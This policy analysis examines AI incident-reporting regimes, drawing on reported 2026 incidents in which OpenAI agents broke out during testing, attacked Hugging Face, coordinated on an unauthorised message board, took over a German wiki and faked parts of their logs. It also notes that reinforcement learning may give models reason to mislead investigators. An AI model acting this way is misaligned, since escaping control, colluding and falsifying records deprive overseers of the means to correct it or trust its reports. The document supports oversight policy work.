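OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face breach, though no law required it to. The investigators were two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), the three investigators found that about 1,200 agents had worked together on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had missed several chances to spot this, the earliest in late May. The public might not have learned as much from a company report alone.

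The inquiry was still narrow. Its title, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a short study of what the agents did, not a full examination of how OpenAI's managers made decisions. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's own technical report short on reflection about decision making and safety culture. That report left out the wiki too. A spokesperson told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated, so an account of one would not have covered the other.

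The investigators also depended on OpenAI for tools. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that they used an estimated $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models to analyze the evidence, and warned that this could weaken their findings. A model might misread or play down what a closely related model did, and a team of three can't check that many messages by hand.

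In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The company signed agreements with four outside groups in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, has since complained that OpenAI limited its assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation. Whichever account is correct, a company that grants access voluntarily can also interpret for itself what it agreed to.

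### What public reports can catch

The AI Incident Database shows how much outsiders can learn without any company's help. Anyone can submit a case to this non-profit project, and its editors group the press articles and other public reports on each event into one numbered incident. The database had passed 1,000 incidents by 2025. It works well for harm that people can see, such as a deepfake scam or a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match.

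The database cannot include an event that nobody has written about. It could not have listed the German wiki before September, or the visa applications until Anthropic announced them. It also tends to miss harm whose victims never learn that AI was involved.

### Britain's reliance on cooperation

The British government chose cooperation over new legislation in its AI white paper of March 2023, which asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles. The paper raised the possibility of statutory reporting for models above a certain size, as Mulani and Whittlestone note, but as a way to track computing power. Three leading labs pledged that June to give the government early access to their models. The government's AI Safety Institute, founded later that year and since renamed the AI Security Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to demand access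 or incident reports.

Labour won the 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but has not passed any yet. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so for now British officials will mostly have to rely on developers to share information voluntarily.

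### Washington's demand

The United States briefly compelled some reporting. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers of the largest models tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, security and safety tests. It did not require regular reports on usage or incidents after release. The department proposed detailed rules but never finalised them, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

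Trump's administration turned to voluntary commitments. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a promise of four layers of controls and audits. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. A task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to put the accord into practice and may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

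The task force took a harder tone on 9 October, after Anthropic told the government about the visa applications. It declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident. The task force invoked national security and a memorandum of understanding with the labs but cited no statute, and Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. On that evidence, the demand has little legal force.

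Developers may have a practical reason to share data even when no law requires it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, a requirement for approval before release, and a company waiting for approval has good reason to keep officials happy. That pressure is weaker for a company with no release pending, and a future administration could abruptly drop the approach.

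The reporting process is still being designed. Hoefer reports that in mid-October the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design it. The federal guidance on control incidents, which came out the next day, is entirely voluntary. It asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and investigate root causes, and it offers channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the agencies.

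Congress could create the missing legal duty to report. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models to cover and, after consulting developers, how serious an event must be before they have to report it.

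Three broader bills were before Congress in early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, with a system for evaluating models and the power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties, but most of its provisions would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

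## Would a wider duty to report produce useful information?

Other industries have had to report failures for decades. Their reports have led to safer procedures and helped remove a dangerous drug from the market, but many have been late, incomplete or hard to compare. Some of the lessons don't apply to general-purpose AI.

### Evidence from other industries

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's pilots.

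The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and mechanics pass on such warnings in confidence. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* notes that NASA, not the aviation regulator, receives the reports and removes identifying details before anyone else sees them. The regulator waives fines and licence suspensions for people who promptly report their own inadvertent violations, but not for accidents or crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of significant accidents under a separate, compulsory system.

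Confidentiality would be harder to arrange for AI than for aviation. Aviation has hundreds of thousands of potential reporters, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. A report of 1,200 agents sharing an unauthorised message board would identify the developer even with the name removed. The aviation scheme also protects individuals who admit their own mistakes, and similar protection may not persuade an AI company with lawyers and shareholders to report.

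Drug regulators have learned a lot from very incomplete data. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Yet reports of deaths from muscle breakdown led Bayer to withdraw its cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001. Staffa, Chang and Green, of the US Food and Drug Administration, later compared the number of reported deaths with the number of prescriptions. They found 3.16 reported deaths per million prescriptions for cerivastatin and no more than 0.19 for any rival drug. Under-reporting alone could explain that gap only if doctors had been at least 16 times as likely to report a death linked to cerivastatin as one linked to a rival.

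That comparison depended on prescription counts, and AI laws don't require developers to supply the equivalent usage data. A drug is also the same compound in every pharmacy, whereas a developer may update an AI model several times a year and an application maker may change the model's instructions overnight.

Hospitals offer a more direct comparison of compulsory and voluntary reporting. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) cites a compulsory New York scheme that recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. A national voluntary scheme collected only 176 from the state over a similar period. The ratio of over 60 to 1 exaggerates the effect of compulsion, because the voluntary scheme was for the most serious events, such as deaths and permanent harm. New York used its data to write procedures against operating on the wrong patient or body part. These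 errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though a drop of eight could be due to chance.

Reports on AI-enabled medical devices often lack the details needed to judge whether AI contributed to an event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined 429 reports and found that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events, but 148 reports contained too little information to tell. The reporting system suits equipment that breaks, but a diagnostic model that becomes less accurate as a hospital's patients change may never produce an obvious malfunction. Failures are even harder to identify in general-purpose models, which, unlike medical devices, have no approved purpose to judge them against.

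The closest precedent for AI is a 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, which requires companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. According to Dixon and Frase, the agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 crashes under the order by May 2023. These figures can't be compared directly because the first counts investigations and the second counts company reports, and more of these cars were on the road by then. But the order produced usable leads. In October 2024, four reports of crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian, prompted an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software.

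The crash data also show how compulsory reports can mislead. At first, Tesla reported many more driver-assistance crashes than other carmakers, partly because its cars automatically transmit data that some rivals' cars do not. An AI developer that monitors its agents closely could look worse than a careless competitor for the same reason. In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise did not mention in its initial reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Video of the crash exposed the omission, but an AI failure may leave no evidence outside the developer's logs.

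### Choosing what triggers a report

Arnold and Llerena point out that a reporting law limited to disasters will mostly cover events that the government and the public already know about. California's rule has this weakness because it applies only to incidents that involve actual harm or a dangerous deception.

A broad trigger could also produce too many reports to review properly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the federal guidance on control incidents, covers significant actions that breach even an operator's "implicit" policies. An agent that reads a folder it wasn't meant to read might qualify, depending on what counts as significant. If a developer ran ten million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 crossed a boundary, it would have 100 incidents a day, or about 36,500 a year. A small state office could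 easily miss a serious one among that many reports.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that near misses and other low-severity events should usually be reported voluntarily. That would limit the number of reports, but it would also let companies decide which warnings to pass on. OpenAI said nothing publicly about its agents' takeover of a German wiki until Reuters exposed it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine safety-critical industries, counts both near misses and events that cause harm as incidents.

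Arnold and Llerena suggest a better test, which is how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Their list would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Regulators could revise the list, since types of event that are alarming at first may become routine.

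If developers must report more kinds of events, each report should require less from them. A developer might send a short notice immediately when an event is severe or new, followed by a full account, and report familiar near misses as periodic totals. This system would still need a definition of "severe". In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response, and proposed a framework to fill the gap.

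### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the think tank GovAI proposed changes to the state and EU rules in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The table lists its recommendations, with a benefit and a difficulty for each.

| Recommendation | Benefit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make reports of near misses compulsory | Warnings before anyone is hurt | Volume; a vague boundary |
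| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Includes unreleased models | May reveal commercial plans |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | Less reliance on the company's account | Few qualified investigators |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Victims know whom to contact | Operators of open-weight agents may remove identifiers |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators can reconstruct events | Storage costs; privacy |
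| Pilot safe harbours | Earlier and more candid reports | May excuse negligence |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Reports lead to repairs | More work for the agency |

The case for covering internal use is the clearest, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends a compulsory scheme, modelled partly on those in nuclear power and aviation, that would cover AI systems only after deployment. Such a rule could miss an attack by an unreleased model.

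Near misses are a harder case. Requiring a report of every one could swamp an agency, so this recommendation needs a severity threshold or periodic totals to be workable. Even then, it would not produce reports of events that nobody noticed, such as the warning signs OpenAI overlooked for weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

The rule on preserving data looks like the best value, since the agency spends almost nothing on it until something goes wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) traces incidents to a system's training and design, the circumstances it was working in, and mistakes in the agent's reasoning. An investigator therefore needs records such as the agent's instructions, reasoning and browsing history, but public incident databases lack most of these. The agents must be unable to alter those records, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs.

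Better tracing would also have saved time in July. Hugging Face announced on the 16th that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn until the 21st that the agent was OpenAI's.

### Combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports

Dixon and Frase, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argue that any single kind of reporting leaves gaps. They would require companies to report defined incidents, which would give the government more consistent data and stop companies from keeping quiet. Voluntary reports would cover events outside the legal definition, and might also make companies less hostile to the mandatory reports. Citizen reports, from members of the public, journalists and watchdogs, would reveal new kinds of harm that neither legislators nor developers had expected.

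All three channels would use a common national framework with standard categories. Dixon and Frase take this lesson from American hospitals. More than half the states based compulsory reporting schemes on one national list, but many changed the list, which made their figures hard to combine. In a follow-up, CSET set out what a compulsory report should contain, including the type of incident. Dixon and Frase also propose an independent investigation agency and the AI equivalent of a flight recorder.

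California already has a basic hybrid system. Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, runs a confidential portal that accepts reports from developers and the public. The law also encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models. The office must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review those from the public, which could go unread if it is short of staff.

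None of the three channels would catch bias that its victims never notice. Checks on a system's decisions across many job applicants would be more likely to reveal it.

### Liability and safe harbours

Aviation offers a partial answer to Hoefer's concern that candid reports could help plaintiffs. US law keeps the safety board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still use the facts behind them. An AI law could likewise protect a company's analysis of its own mistakes without hiding what happened.

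*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests liability safe harbours as part of a regulatory regime. Under a separate, voluntary arrangement, developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith.

A safe harbour should be narrow. Reducing a regulator's penalty for a prompt, complete report would encourage candour, but cancelling a victim's claim would take away their chance of compensation to get the government information. The aviation rule's exclusion of deliberate violations also makes sense for AI, because a company shouldn't be able to take a known risk and then avoid the penalty by reporting it. GovAI's suggestion of a trial is sensible, since AI companies have more at stake than a pilot facing a suspended licence.

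### Secrets, security and missed incidents

An incident report could describe an unpatched vulnerability or a valuable training method, so companies have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and publishing such a report immediately would be reckless. But if the report never leaves the agency, other developers cannot learn from it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict how officials share what they learn about internal use, because federal agencies may be better able to act on it. Officials could share technical details with those who can fix a flaw, then publish the general lesson once it is safe.

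Reporting rules can also reward companies for not looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a duty that applies only to risks found in an assessment. Without minimum standards for that assessment, a company can avoid reporting by doing the assessment badly or skipping it. Deadlines that run from discovery create a similar problem, because a company that never checks its agents' logs never triggers them.

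Minimum monitoring standards would help. Regulators could require developers to review agent logs within a set time, and penalise them for overlooking obvious incidents as well as for hiding known ones. They could also avoid treating a high number of reports as proof of poor safety. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers submit some reports in anonymised and aggregated form, so that companies don't suffer for finding problems. But there are so few frontier developers that this would work better for totals than for detailed accounts.

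### Whether agencies can use the reports

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Developers choose their own risk controls and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues expect the state's early decision about how to sort incident information by urgency to shape its handling of AI risks for years. They also say the state must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

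Sorting the reports requires people who can tell a faulty test from a model's attempt to escape. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states will have enough expertise or resources for national-security matters, and expect them to rely to some extent on outside auditors. New York has created a dedicated office, but even specialists could do little with reports as brief as those California requires. An agency needs the power to ask follow-up questions and, in serious cases, to inspect the developer's records.

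A small agency could start by requiring full reports for a narrow class of cases and totals for the rest, then widen the duty as it hires staff. The main danger is that this temporary limit becomes permanent.

### What can work for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot report uses that it cannot see. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026, in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. They argue that thresholds based on training compute cannot account for agents like these. They propose judging risk by an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and its setting, and spreading reporting duties along the supply chain.

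Hosting companies can see how much activity a rented server handles and may receive complaints about attacks coming from it. They could report incidents they learn about, along with total usage for popular models. Requiring them to search customers' prompts for incidents would raise the objection about state surveillance again.

Download platforms can count downloads, post warnings and withdraw a faulty version of a model. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one copy may serve a million people while another may never be used. Withdrawing a model also doesn't delete the copies people already have.

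**Application makers** are better placed to provide useful information, because they know what task the model was doing and which safeguards they had added, and they hear from users when it fails. US hospitals already have to tell both the regulator and the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused a death. A similar rule for high-risk AI applications would let a model's developer learn of a fault and warn other companies. Regulators would have to keep costs low for small businesses, perhaps by requiring reports only of serious harm.

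Users and independent researchers could report what these companies miss or prefer to keep quiet, as researchers did when they found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. Matias and Zhang call for infrastructure that makes reporting easier and for strong standards on conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can give the model an incentive to mislead investigators. An agent's own explanation of an incident is therefore weak evidence.

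Governments have not yet settled how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists this as a subject for future work.

Even a well-designed reporting system would miss much of what happens on private machines. Criminals won't report their own attacks. If a worm like the one in the Toronto demonstration got loose, its victims could report the damage, but investigators might never find out which model powered it without the operator's logs.
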